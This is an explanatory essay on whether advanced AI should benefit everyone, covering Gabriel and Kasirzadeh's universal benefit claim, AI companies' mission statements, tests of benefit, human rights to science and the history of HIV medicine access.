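# Should advanced AI benefit everyone? The moral arguments for and against a universal standard

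## What does it mean to say that AGI should benefit everyone?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the cognitive work people can do. Companies trying to build it, including OpenAI and Meta, say it should benefit everyone. That statement can be read as a hope or a sales pitch, but philosophers have asked whether it is also a moral requirement, so that people who gained nothing from AGI would have a legitimate complaint against those who gained a great deal. This is a question of distributive justice, the part of political philosophy concerned with how to divide benefits and burdens. Most of the arguments on both sides are older than computers and concern property, charity, luck and what rich countries owe to poor ones.

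*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the fullest argument that benefiting everyone is a moral requirement, and it begins with two inventions. The first is obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed in the early 1600s for complicated births. The alternatives were a caesarean section that often killed the mother, an attempt to break her pubic bone, or a dangerous late termination. The Chamberlens kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, carrying it in closed bags and using it under surgical drapes so that nobody could copy it. Other doctors got forceps only after 1723, when the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device of his own. Within a decade they were standard practice, first in Europe and then more widely.

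The other invention is the three-point seat belt, which the engineer Nils Bohlin designed at Volvo in 1959. Volvo filed an open patent, so any manufacturer could use the design without paying royalties, and adoption spread quickly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that the belt halved the rate of injury in accidents and raised the odds of surviving a serious crash by a third. They estimate that it saved between 250,000 and 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

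The comparison shows that people decide how far the benefits of an invention spread, and that lives can depend on the decision. It is less useful as a guide to AI. The Chamberlens hid their device altogether, whereas an AI company that sells to anyone who can pay is neither hiding its technology nor giving it away, and most of the disagreement is about cases like this. Volvo gave a design to rival carmakers rather than belts to people, so somebody who never rode in a car got nothing from the open patent. Both inventions also do only one job, while the claim that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh go on to defend is about technologies that change most of life at once.

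### The universal benefit claim

They conclude that every person is morally entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They call this the Central Claim, though "universal benefit claim" is more descriptive. They also write that the benefits of advanced technology "belong to the world". This bolder wording can mislead, because they mean that everyone has a claim to some of the benefit, not that humanity should hold the patents or the shares.

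The claim covers everyone alive, including people who made no direct material contribution to the technology. This differs from the more familiar view that a new technology should do more good than harm overall. A technology could greatly raise the world's total income while leaving a hundred million people no better off, and under the universal benefit claim each of those people would still have a complaint, however large the total gain.

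Each person can claim a material benefit, meaning a good, a service or income that they actually receive. An opportunity to benefit is not enough, and neither is freedom from interference. If a company opens its chatbot to the whole world, a farmer with no electricity is legally free to use it but gets nothing. The farmer could still benefit without using the technology, either through an intermediary, such as a clinic that runs on better software, or through redistribution of the money the technology earns. It is harder than it looks to tell whether someone has benefited, and compared with what.

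The principle applies only to technologies that are transformational, meaning that they profoundly affect many aspects of life, and beneficial, meaning that one can expect them to create enormous value if people distribute and use them well. Historical examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they spread across the whole economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that AI may soon fit this description, but their argument does not depend on it. If advanced AI disappointed, the principle might not apply to it. People can therefore accept or reject the principle regardless of whether, or how soon, they expect AGI.

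The claim that AGI should benefit everyone is often grouped with two related ideas. One is that everybody should have a say in how companies and governments run AI. The other is that somebody must keep its dangers under control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think both are probably true but treat them as separate questions. A benevolent monopoly could send every person on Earth a generous cheque without consulting anyone, which would satisfy the universal benefit claim but fail badly on governance. A global assembly could vote, by fair procedures, for a plan that leaves some people with nothing. Controlling risk is also a separate question from who benefits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but adopting every such limit would still leave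 open who gets the gains.

The claim is also weaker than its universal wording suggests, because it offers only a pro tanto reason, meaning one that has real weight but can be outweighed by other reasons. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to turn up, and a medical emergency on the way outweighs it without showing that the promise was empty. Danger could outweigh the reason to share AI's benefits in the same way. Where a technology can do serious harm as well as good, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept restrictions on sharing the knowledge behind it, and they suggest delivering the benefit in a safer form, such as a finished service. They conclude that, with the world as it is, something significant is due to everybody in almost all cases, and that an arrangement which ignores this is presumptively unjust, but they do not offer a final verdict on what morality requires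 in any given case.

They also leave the method of sharing open, describing the claim as largely "mechanism agnostic". Free or subsidised access could satisfy it, as could ordinary sales at prices that don't keep people out, or a fund that pays out part of the profits. The shares don't have to be equal either. Inventors and investors may get more than others, and the claim excludes only a moral right to keep all of the benefit. This flexibility makes the claim easier to accept but less specific about what it requires. A company could accept it and still dispute whether it owes the world a free app or a tenth of its revenue.

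### How the idea reached company policy

The idea predates the 2026 paper by more than a decade. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which developers should build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) only for the benefit of all of humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Three years later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 principles from a conference in California. Other principles on the list refer to all humanity, but the one named "Shared Benefit" sets a looser standard: AI technologies "should benefit and empower as many people as possible".

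The difference between "everyone" and "as many people as possible" matters. In Conn's (2018) *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, a collection of reactions to the Shared Benefit principle, the philosopher Patrick Lin worried that the principle brings in consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. Someone who only counts beneficiaries can justify sacrificing a small group for the sake of a larger one. The universal benefit claim is less open to this objection, because each person has a claim of their own that benefits to others don't cancel, however many others there are. John Havens, who directed an initiative on AI ethics at the engineering association IEEE, wanted the principle to hold regardless of wealth. The psychologist Joshua Greene defended it as a way of saying "It's not yours" to whoever gets the technology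 first, a commitment made before anybody knows who that will be.

OpenAI adopted the universal wording in its 2018 Charter, which still contained it in June 2026. In the Charter, the company states that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", promises to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", and declares that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must. Whether such promises bind a company is a separate question. The Charter also defines AGI in more economic terms than usual, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

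OpenAI's mission statement has changed more in its tax filings. The article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the statements in all nine filings. Most of the attention went to the removal of the word "safely", but another deletion matters more to the question of who gains. Every filing from 2016 to 2023 included the aim that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The 2024 filing has only the sentence about benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI says its goal did not change with the wording, but "evenly" was the only word in the mission about how much each person should get. The remaining sentence, like the minimal form of the universal benefit claim, is compatible with a future in which everybody gains a little and a few people gain almost everything.

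In 2026 OpenAI became more specific about how people would benefit. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* of putting general AI in the hands of "as many people as possible", and of a "universal prosperity" for which governments may need to consider new economic models. He listed democratic decisions about AI under a separate principle, much as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate benefit from governance. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) set the goal in *Built for broad benefit* of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". Taken literally, this benefit is universal and material, since each person would receive a tool. They are more guarded about income, saying that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity that AI creates. Under the universal benefit claim, an opportunity for a share is not enough. OpenAI also has a charitable route. Its earlier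 post *Built to benefit everyone* (a title NDTV also used when reporting the June plan) announced an initial $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks.

Meta's version is *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He promises every person a capable personal agent and "free or affordable access" to Meta's tools, with free versions available to billions of people. Users who want more computing power would bid for it in an auction, which he expects to keep prices as low as possible and to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people are willing to pay, which depends on how much money they have. A student in Lagos might benefit far more from an hour of computing than a hedge fund would, yet be outbid every time.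 The essay also includes a plan to spend money directly on a narrower group. Meta will set up a fund for communities where companies are building data centres, CBS News reported, and The Wall Street Journal put its size at $1 billion.

So both companies expect people to benefit mainly by using AI, but many people lack internet access or more basic necessities. Drawing on World Bank figures from 2025, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, and that over a billion people lack essential goods and services. They cite the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, as reporting that two billion people have no internet access. They also report that hunger affects 650 million people and that 150 million children have stunted growth. A free AI agent does nothing directly for someone who is offline.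 It might help a good deal indirectly, through cheaper medicine or better harvests, but that benefit depends on hospitals, roads and governments that the AI companies do not run.

### Who has to act

If everyone has a claim, someone has to meet it. Philosophers call that party the duty-bearer, which may be a person, a company or a state. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe two views of who the duty-bearer is, first when discussing human rights and again when discussing fairness.

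On the institutional view, these duties belong first to institutions, above all to states, each of which must look after the people within its borders. When a state cannot or will not do this, responsibility passes to richer states or to whoever else can help. On the interactional view, every agent has these duties directly, so a company has them even if no government has failed. Duties to help are "imperfect" in Kant's sense, meaning that they are stringent but leave the agent some choice about how to fulfil them. The usual guide is to do one's fair share, and some philosophers add that one should do more when others are not doing theirs.

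Suppose a government cannot staff its rural clinics, and an AI company has a diagnostic system that nurses there could use. On the institutional view, the company owes the clinics' patients nothing until their own government has fallen short. The company's ability to help matters only after that, as does the ability of every rich country with an aid budget. On the interactional view, the company has owed something all along, but it might reasonably spend its share on malaria nets and keep the diagnostic system for paying customers.

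That last possibility is awkward for the universal benefit claim, which is supposed to be a claim specifically on the technology's benefits. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the makers of a technology can often do the most good through it, partly because it can get around institutions that block other kinds of help. This is plausible for a phone network but less obvious for a diagnostic system that needs a nurse, a power supply and a stocked pharmacy. There, the practical answer may be to pay for the nurse, and the money can come from taxes on AI profits as well as from voluntary giving by AI companies.

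They apply the argument to "technologists", a term they use not only for engineers but also for the executives, investors and policymakers who decide what happens to a technology. Both work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, though they write in their own names and state that the paper does not necessarily reflect the company's views or policies. Their jobs are a reason to look closely at the parts of the argument that would suit a large AI developer, such as the claim that ordinary sales may sometimes be enough. Other parts suit their employer less. They doubt that wages, taxes and payments to suppliers fairly repay everyone whose work goes into a technology like AI, and they think that when governments fail to act, more of the burden falls on those who control the technology.

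Because many states leave basic needs unmet, both views will often imply that a rich AI company has some duty to help. But under a well-run system of taxes and transfers, an institutionalist could say that the company had done its part by paying its taxes and obeying the law, while an interactionist would still ask whether it was doing its fair share.

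## How could we tell whether everyone had benefited?

A company or government that accepts a duty to share the benefits of AI needs a way to tell when it has done enough. Economists and philosophers have several tests for this, but the tests come from rival theories of justice, and the same outcome can pass one and fail another.

The simplest test ranks outcomes by total income, regardless of who gets it. Under the Pareto test, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, an outcome is an improvement if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. The universal benefit claim needs a stricter version, in which every person gains. In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which an outcome passes if the winners gain enough to fully compensate the losers and still be ahead, whether or not they actually pay.

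Other tests measure how well off people end up. One sets a minimum that nobody may fall below. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, citing the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, note that this could be a poverty line or the threshold for a minimally decent life. Another gives priority to the worst off. Its strictest form favors whichever outcome leaves the poorest person with the most. The most demanding test requires equal shares, which could mean equal incomes or, less drastically, an equal split of whatever the technology adds.

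### A worked example

Suppose a population has three groups of equal size. Each person has an income of 1 in the poorest group, 10 in the middle group and 50 in the richest group. How companies and governments use a new technology determines which of four outcomes follows. The totals below count one person from each group.

| Outcome | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Total | Sum of logarithms | Groups that gain | Everyone on at least 3? |
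|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 10 | 50 | 61 | 6.21 | – | No |
| A | 1 | 10 | 150 | 161 | 7.31 | Richest only | No |
| B | 3 | 20 | 90 | 113 | 8.59 | All three | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 30 | 120 | 150.8 | 7.97 | Middle and richest | No |
| D | 1.1 | 11 | 140 | 152.1 | 7.43 | All three | No |

Economists often use the sum of the natural logarithms of how much money each person has as a rough measure of well-being. This measure reflects the idea that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so going from 1 to 2 units of money counts as much as going from 50 to 100.

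Outcome A has the largest total, but two-thirds of the population gain nothing from it. It is still a Pareto improvement in the ordinary sense, because nobody loses. B has by far the smallest total but the highest sum of logarithms. It also leaves the poorest group with the most and is the only outcome in which everybody reaches 3. The total and the sum of logarithms rank the four outcomes in opposite orders. Other numbers would not always reverse the order completely, but the choice of measure can decide the answer.

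None of the four gives equal shares. Even under B, the richest group takes 40 of the 52 that the technology adds. The ratio of its income to the poorest group's falls from 50 to 30, but the gap between them grows from 49 to 87, so whether B reduces inequality depends on whether one measures the ratio or the gap.

If we compare each outcome with incomes before the technology, the universal benefit claim rules out A and C and allows B and D. The claim differs from simply favouring the poor. The sum of logarithms ranks C second because the middle group's large gain makes up for the poorest group losing a fifth of its income. A minimum income of 3 would permit an outcome of 3, 10 and 150, in which the middle group gains nothing. Under the universal benefit claim, the middle group would have a complaint even though it isn't poor.

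All four outcomes pass the Kaldor–Hicks test, including C, where the winners gain 90 in total and the losers lose only 0.2. The test therefore rules out none of them, but there is a good argument behind it. If the richest group in A gave 2 to the poorest group and 10 to the middle group, the three groups would have 3, 20 and 138, which is better than B for the richest and no worse for anyone else. Even if half the money were lost in the transfer, the richest group could give 24 and keep 126, compared with 90 under B. People who care about the poor therefore have a reason to want the largest total, provided that the transfer happens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh can accept this, since they allow redistribution as a way of meeting the claim. But an outcome can pass the Kaldor–Hicks test without any transfer, and without one the poorest group in A still has only 1.

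### Compared with what?

D is a harder case for the universal benefit claim than A or C, because everybody does gain. The poorest group goes from 1 to 1.1, while the richest takes 90 of the 91.1 that the technology adds. But the poorest group's gain depends on comparing its income with what it had before. If ordinary growth would have taken the group to 1.5 without the technology, then the technology has harmed these people by leaving them 0.4 worse off than they would have been.

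The baseline is the situation used for comparison, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not specify one. The past is the easiest baseline to measure, but using it credits or blames the technology for everything else that happened in the meantime. For example, if a drought would have cut the poorest group's income to 0.5, then even A, which keeps them at 1, has done them a lot of good, though a comparison with the past would show no gain. Comparing each outcome with what would have happened without the technology avoids this problem, so it is the better baseline in principle. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so people with a stake in the answer have plenty of room to dispute it.

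The estimated benefit also depends on what we compare against. If a company had never built its system, a rival might have released a similar one six months later. The company would then have given the world six months of benefits, which may be worth a lot but is far less than it could claim by comparing itself with a world without AI. That larger comparison seems right for judging the technology as a whole, but the rival's release seems the right one for judging a single company.

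A baseline also keeps us from counting gains while ignoring losses. A translator who loses her livelihood to AI and gets a free translation app has received a material benefit, but she still seems to have grounds for complaint. The test should be whether she is better off overall, with her losses included.

Even with the right baseline, D can pass a literal reading of the universal benefit claim. If the poorest group would have stayed at 1, D gives them a real gain of 0.1. The claim therefore also needs a requirement about size, such as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's conclusion that "something significant is owed to all". To pass, each person's income must then exceed their baseline income by at least some amount *s*. If *s* is 1, only B passes, whether the poorest group's baseline is 1 or 1.5.

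It is hard to say how large *s* should be. A gain of 0.1 is a tenth of the poorest group's income, or 30 cents a day for somebody living on $3 a day. That is worth having, but it looks insulting, mainly because it is about a thousandth of what the technology added. So "significant" could mean that the benefit matters in the person's life or that it is a decent share of the available gains, and a benefit can easily meet one standard without the other. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh name no figure, but write that the amount depends on, among other things, whether people's human rights are unmet, how much benefit the technology can unlock, what different people contributed to it, and whether states are doing their fair share. Two people could agree on all of these and still disagree widely about the number.

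The example also assumes that everyone in a group fares equally well. Real statistics are mostly averages, which can rise even when some people lose. Among eight billion people, some will have gained nothing, if only because they died before the technology arrived, so no technology could meet the standard if we read it literally. A more usable reading is that nobody should miss out when others could have foreseen and prevented it without undue burden.

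### Who is included in "everyone"?

Future people are hard to leave out, because advanced AI could affect their lives even more than it affects people alive today. But a technology that changes the whole economy also changes who meets whom and when they have children. Most people born a century from now would therefore never have existed without it, so one cannot say how well off they would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it undermines any test that compares each person with a baseline. A minimum standard still works, because one can judge whether people in 2126 will have enough without knowing who would have lived in their place.

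Animals are hard to include for a different reason. Material benefit makes some sense for a dog that gets better veterinary care but very little for a cod, and many animals have more to lose from technology than to gain. If AI helped trawlers find every remaining shoal, seafood might get cheaper for everyone, and the universal benefit claim would cover only that gain, not the harm to the fish. One could correct this by treating harm to animals as a separate limit on what people may do, without requiring that animals share in the benefits.

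It is uncertain whether any AI system could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would follow if some could. Software is easy to copy, so digital minds might soon outnumber people. They might also get far more well-being out of the same resources, because they could think thousands of times faster than humans and need far fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". It resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to give it everything.

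If the largest-total test measures well-being, it would give nearly everything to digital minds. Equal shares would have much the same result if every copy counted as a claimant, and anyone with enough hardware could win a larger share for their own side by making more copies. Under the universal benefit claim, each person keeps a claim however many other claimants there are, and some digital minds might be very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind with a preference that there be at least fourteen stars. But a significant benefit for each of a trillion copies could still use up what people need. Shulman and Bostrom argue that most reasonable moral views face some version of this problem, because digital minds could have stronger claims than humans to state aid and scarce resources. They recommend planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. A promise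 to benefit everyone is also much easier to keep if those who make it control how many new claimants there will be.

### Who decides what a benefit is?

Income is only a stand-in for a better life, and philosophers disagree about what makes a life better. On some theories, a person's life improves when she gets what she wants, so she is the main authority on whether it has improved. On objective list theories, as Shulman and Bostrom and others call them, things like knowledge and friendship make her life better in a way that does not depend wholly on her attitudes, so an outsider could sometimes know better than she does whether her life has improved.

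Outsiders can also choose a bad measure. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, describe an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It relied on how much a patient's healthcare had cost, so it rejected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients and denied care to people who needed it. A hospital that checked only whether the algorithm predicted costs accurately could have missed the problem.

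Mohamed and colleagues draw on decolonial theory, which studies how colonial patterns of power have outlasted colonial rule. They cite a review of AI ethics guidelines which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented in the debate. They also criticise the Asilomar principles, the source of the "Shared Benefit" principle, for not addressing whose values they represent or the inequalities that spread benefits and risks unevenly. Countries sometimes reject what others propose as a common good. At the 2019 G20 summit, several developing countries, among them India, Indonesia and South Africa, refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on cross-border data, because they thought it did not reflect their priorities.

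Their remedy is partly co-development, which means designing a system together with the people who will live with it. Two projects in New Zealand illustrate the difference this can make. Mohamed and colleagues report that when the government used predictive algorithms to guide child welfare interventions, it initially targeted Māori. An Indigenous-led project has used AI to help revive the Māori language, a purpose chosen by Māori people rather than by officials. According to Science News' *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, the journalist Karen Hao holds this project up as a model in *Empire of AI* (2025), her critical history of OpenAI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also support co-development, because they think the universal benefit claim applies to how a technology is designed as well as how it is distributed.

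Co-development also has problems. Communities disagree internally, and the people who come to meetings may not be those with the greatest needs. People who have always had little may not ask for much. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge related dangers in decolonial theory, such as presuming to speak for the oppressed or dividing the world crudely into the West and the rest. Consultation also can't establish whether a medicine works. It would be sensible for the people affected to decide which changes count as improvements, and for independent researchers to measure whether they happened.

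### Is the phrase too vague to be useful?

With so many choices left open, a promise to benefit all of humanity may commit nobody to anything. Hao makes the strongest version of this objection in *Empire of AI*. In a passage that the website PrometheusRoot quotes, she writes that OpenAI's mission is "so vague that it can be interpreted and reinterpreted" to centralise talent, capital and resources however the person in charge wants. She compares this with what Napoleon did to the motto of the French Revolution. On this view, the vagueness is harmful because it gives powerful people a noble justification for whatever they already planned to do.

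Hao has some evidence that the mission has worked this way. In *How AI Companies Became Empires*, Guillermo de Haro recounts her argument that OpenAI first attracted researchers by competing with Google on mission instead of salary. She told Hendrix, in *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), that the company later defended its use of low-paid data workers to her by saying the work was necessary to achieve its mission of benefiting humanity. The workers were Kenyans who read and classified violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a content filter, and Hao puts their pay at $2 an hour. In response, she wondered whom OpenAI counted as part of humanity.

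Part of the trouble is that people don't agree on what AGI is or what is good for humanity, as Hao points out in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) adds that uncertainty about what AGI would be used for lets its supporters present it as the solution to almost any global problem. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes a similar point and calls for more specific goals. Yet if researchers insist on one overarching goal, it recommends the "support and benefit of human beings", which is hardly more precise than OpenAI's mission.

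The courts have not settled what that mission requires either. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) explains that the statement in OpenAI's tax filings has legal weight because the US tax authority can use it to judge whether the non-profit still deserves its exemption. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. In May 2026 a federal jury found that he had waited too long to sue (Taha, 2026, *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI*). According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the jury did not rule on whether the company had strayed from its founding purpose.

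The objection is right as a criticism of the slogan. All four outcomes in the worked example raise total income, so a company could describe any of them as benefiting humanity, including the one that makes the poorest people poorer. OpenAI's account of the phrase has also varied. In March, OpenAI (2024) said its mission included "helping create broadly distributed benefits", but it dropped the wording about wide and even distribution from its tax filing for that year.

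The universal benefit claim is less vulnerable. If past incomes are the baseline, it excludes A and C under any definition of "significant", and a principle can settle some cases while remaining uncertain in others. Courts regularly apply the requirement to take reasonable care without an exact definition of it, and driving blindfolded clearly violates that requirement. Companies' use of the principle as publicity does not count against it either, just as a bank that advertises its honesty to attract customers still ought to be honest.

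Hao's point about power is harder to answer. A precise definition would not help much if the company making the promise could also choose the baseline, measure the results and rewrite the definition afterwards. To be bound by its promise, the company would have to publish the test before the results were in and let someone else apply it.

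## Do human rights give everyone a claim to new technology?

International law already includes a right to share in the benefits of science. Its wording covers everyone and every technology, much as the universal benefit claim does, but governments have done little to fulfil it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this right but build their argument on more familiar ones, such as the rights to food, health and education, and on the technology people need to enjoy them. The argument works best for a medicine that patients would die without and is weaker for most of what AI does today.

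### The right to share in science

Article 27(1) of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Article 27(2), where Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mistakenly place this right, protects authors' "moral and material interests" in their scientific, literary and artistic work. The two rights can conflict, since an author's material interest may lie in charging a price that others can't pay.

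*Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) traces the idea to a draft declaration by jurists from Latin America and elsewhere in the Americas, which included a "Right to Share in Benefits of Science". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh report that Latin American delegates then championed it at the UN because they saw access to science as a precondition for economic development.

Unlike the Declaration, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) is a treaty. It came into force in 1976. States that ratify it recognise, under Article 15, everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, signed the Covenant but never ratified it. Even elsewhere, governments and activists have rarely used the right. The Treatment Action Group (2020), which campaigns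 on HIV treatment, notes that scholars have called it "the forgotten human right". The relevant treaty text has fewer than 150 words, so it gave governments and activists little detail to rely on.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the Covenant, filled some of the gap with its *General comment No. 25* (2020). It counts knowledge as a benefit of science, along with material results such as vaccines and fertilisers. It wants states to use as much of their available resources as they can to help people benefit from new technologies. But the core obligations, which states must treat as a priority, are narrower. They include providing access to applications of science that are critical for people's health or for their other rights under the Covenant. A government therefore has a stronger duty to give its citizens access to a cancer drug than to video-editing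 software.

The committee accepts that patents encourage research, but says states must prevent unreasonably high prices for essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks from undermining people's rights. It is less specific about AI. It expects AI to bring large gains in productivity as well as unemployment and discrimination, and asks states to expand the benefits, reduce the risks and make big technology companies check their effects on human rights.

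None of this forces a government to act. Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain* that the comment is non-binding, so its influence depends on whether others accept it as legitimate. Legal recognition doesn't settle the moral question either. The Universal Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which many people would hesitate to treat as equal to a right not to starve.

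### From basic needs to a claim on technology

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid that problem by relying on a short list of basic needs. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. Everyone has a right to the essentials of a minimally decent life, including food, health care, shelter and education.
2. Some people lack these essentials, and a particular technology is necessary to secure them, or is the best feasible way to do so.
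3. A person with a right to something essential has a claim to the means of getting it, against whoever has the duty to help.
4. These people therefore have a claim to the technology, or to what it produces.

The first step is hard to reject. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thought that anyone who isn't simply an egoist will recognise some minimal duty towards people facing starvation or early death from easily preventable disease. Some libertarians would still object that people have a right not to be harmed but no right to be helped. The third step needs a limit, because a right to health can't be a right to every treatment at any cost.

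Most of the difficulty is in the second step, which combines two different tests. Under the strict test, the technology must be necessary, meaning that nothing else would secure the right. A phone network after an earthquake or a vaccine during an epidemic might qualify. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that the urgency of such cases is usually thought to override an owner's right to exclusive control. Under the looser test, the technology only has to be important, meaning that it is the best option given the money and institutions that exist. A child in a village without a secondary school could learn from a teacher, so an AI tutor isn't necessary. But if the government won't send a teacher, the tutor may still be the child's best option.

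The strict test gives odd results when there is more than one remedy. Suppose two companies each own a drug that cures the same fatal disease. Neither drug is strictly necessary, so each company could turn a dying patient away by pointing to the other. But the patient surely has a claim to one of them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make the related point that the weight of a claim depends on how badly off the person is rather than on one particular way of helping them.

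A weakness of the looser test is that the best feasible option depends on what other people choose to do. If an education ministry refuses to hire teachers, an AI tutor becomes the best option, which may suit companies that sell tutors. The test also requires evidence that a technology is better than the alternatives. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that technology often has advantages over money, because foreign aid comes with conditions and distortions, and reforming institutions can take decades. They cite research from low-income countries linking phones to better livelihoods, education and public health. This is good evidence that technology can help poor people, but it doesn't show that a phone helps a family more than its price in cash would.

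Most ordinary uses of AI fail the strict test, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh more or less concede. They suggest exceptions for forecasting extreme weather and coordinating emergency responses. More uses would pass the looser test, such as a diagnostic system in a clinic without a doctor, provided that it works there and nothing better is available. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't think AI is yet important or pervasive enough for such claims to be widespread, but they expect that this could change.

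People may have a claim to AI's products before they have one to AI itself. If an AI system designed the only cure for a fatal disease, patients would need the cure, not access to the system. The cure would pass the strict test even if the system did not. The history of medicines would then be the most useful precedent.

### What happened with HIV medicines

HIV treatment clearly passes the strict test. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, and before they existed, HIV infection was almost always fatal. Yet in the early 2000s, most people who needed the drugs did not have them. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* cites a World Health Organization estimate that six million people could benefit from them immediately, while only 300,000 were getting them.

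Price was a large part of the problem. In rich countries, a year's treatment cost several thousand dollars. Patents helped to keep prices high because a patent gives its holder a temporary exclusive right to sell an invention, and so a good deal of freedom to set the price. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) explains that global trade rules agreed in 1994 required many developing countries to offer patents on medicines for the first time.

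Generic medicines, which are copies made by other manufacturers, could be sold for much less. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a three-drug combination for less than a dollar a day, according to *Does the political will exist to bring quality-assured and affordable drugs* (2019). Indian companies later quoted $140 for a year's supply, while leading Western companies quoted $500 for branded drugs. The average price of a year's treatment in Haiti fell from $12,569 in May 2001 to $1,484 in May 2002, while in Mexico it fell only from $3,914 to $3,820.

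In November 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, known as the Doha Declaration. TRIPS is the WTO agreement that contains the patent rules. The members acknowledged that patents are important for developing new medicines, but agreed that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. They also affirmed that governments could issue compulsory licences, which allow a manufacturer to make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent.

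The number of people on treatment worldwide then rose from 7.6 million in 2010 to 32.1 million in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026). UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that about 29 million of the people now treated live in developing countries, nearly a hundred times the 300,000 of the early 2000s. Annual deaths fell from 2.1 million in 2004 to 570,000 in 2025.

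It is less clear how much of this was due to Doha. 't Hoen and colleagues call the fall in prices essential and credit a political campaign that cleared the way for generics. They are well informed but not neutral, since two of them worked for organisations promoting access to medicines. Cipla made its offer before the Doha meeting, so prices had already begun to fall. Cheap drugs also needed buyers and quality checks. The Global Fund, an international fund for fighting AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, paid for many of them, and the World Health Organization began vetting generics in 2003. Price is no longer the main obstacle everywhere. About nine million people with HIV still go untreated, and allAfrica's *Access Is Key to Ending Aids, UN Warns, in Call to Action* (2026) reports that the UN blames poverty, stigma, discrimination and restrictive laws. The history therefore supports a claim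 to the medicine, but it also shows that patients needed much more than permission for companies to copy it.

Permission to copy would do even less for AI than for drugs. A patent application has to describe the invention, so a competent manufacturer can make a patented drug once the law allows it. AI companies usually keep their most capable models secret, and running a model takes expensive computing power. For a compulsory licence to have the same effect for AI, a government would have to make the company hand over the model or serve the people who need it.

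Lenacapavir, a newer HIV drug, illustrates the looser test better. It is an injection, given twice a year, that prevents infection. Condoms and daily pills also prevent infection, so lenacapavir isn't strictly necessary, but it may be the best feasible protection for a young woman who cannot safely keep pills at home. UNAIDS expects generic versions to cost $40 per person per year in eligible lower-income countries from 2027. If she has a claim to the drug at that price, the strict test is wrong to require that a technology be necessary.

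### Which technologies, and for how long?

One objection is that the argument covers only some technologies. A better telescope, for example, may be valuable without securing anyone's basic rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this for narrow discoveries, but reply that general-purpose technologies are different because almost every basic right now depends on technology of some kind. This is true of societies as a whole, but it establishes less about what each person can claim. A patient has a claim to a working hospital, which needs semiconductors, but that doesn't obviously give her a claim to a share of the semiconductor industry's earnings.

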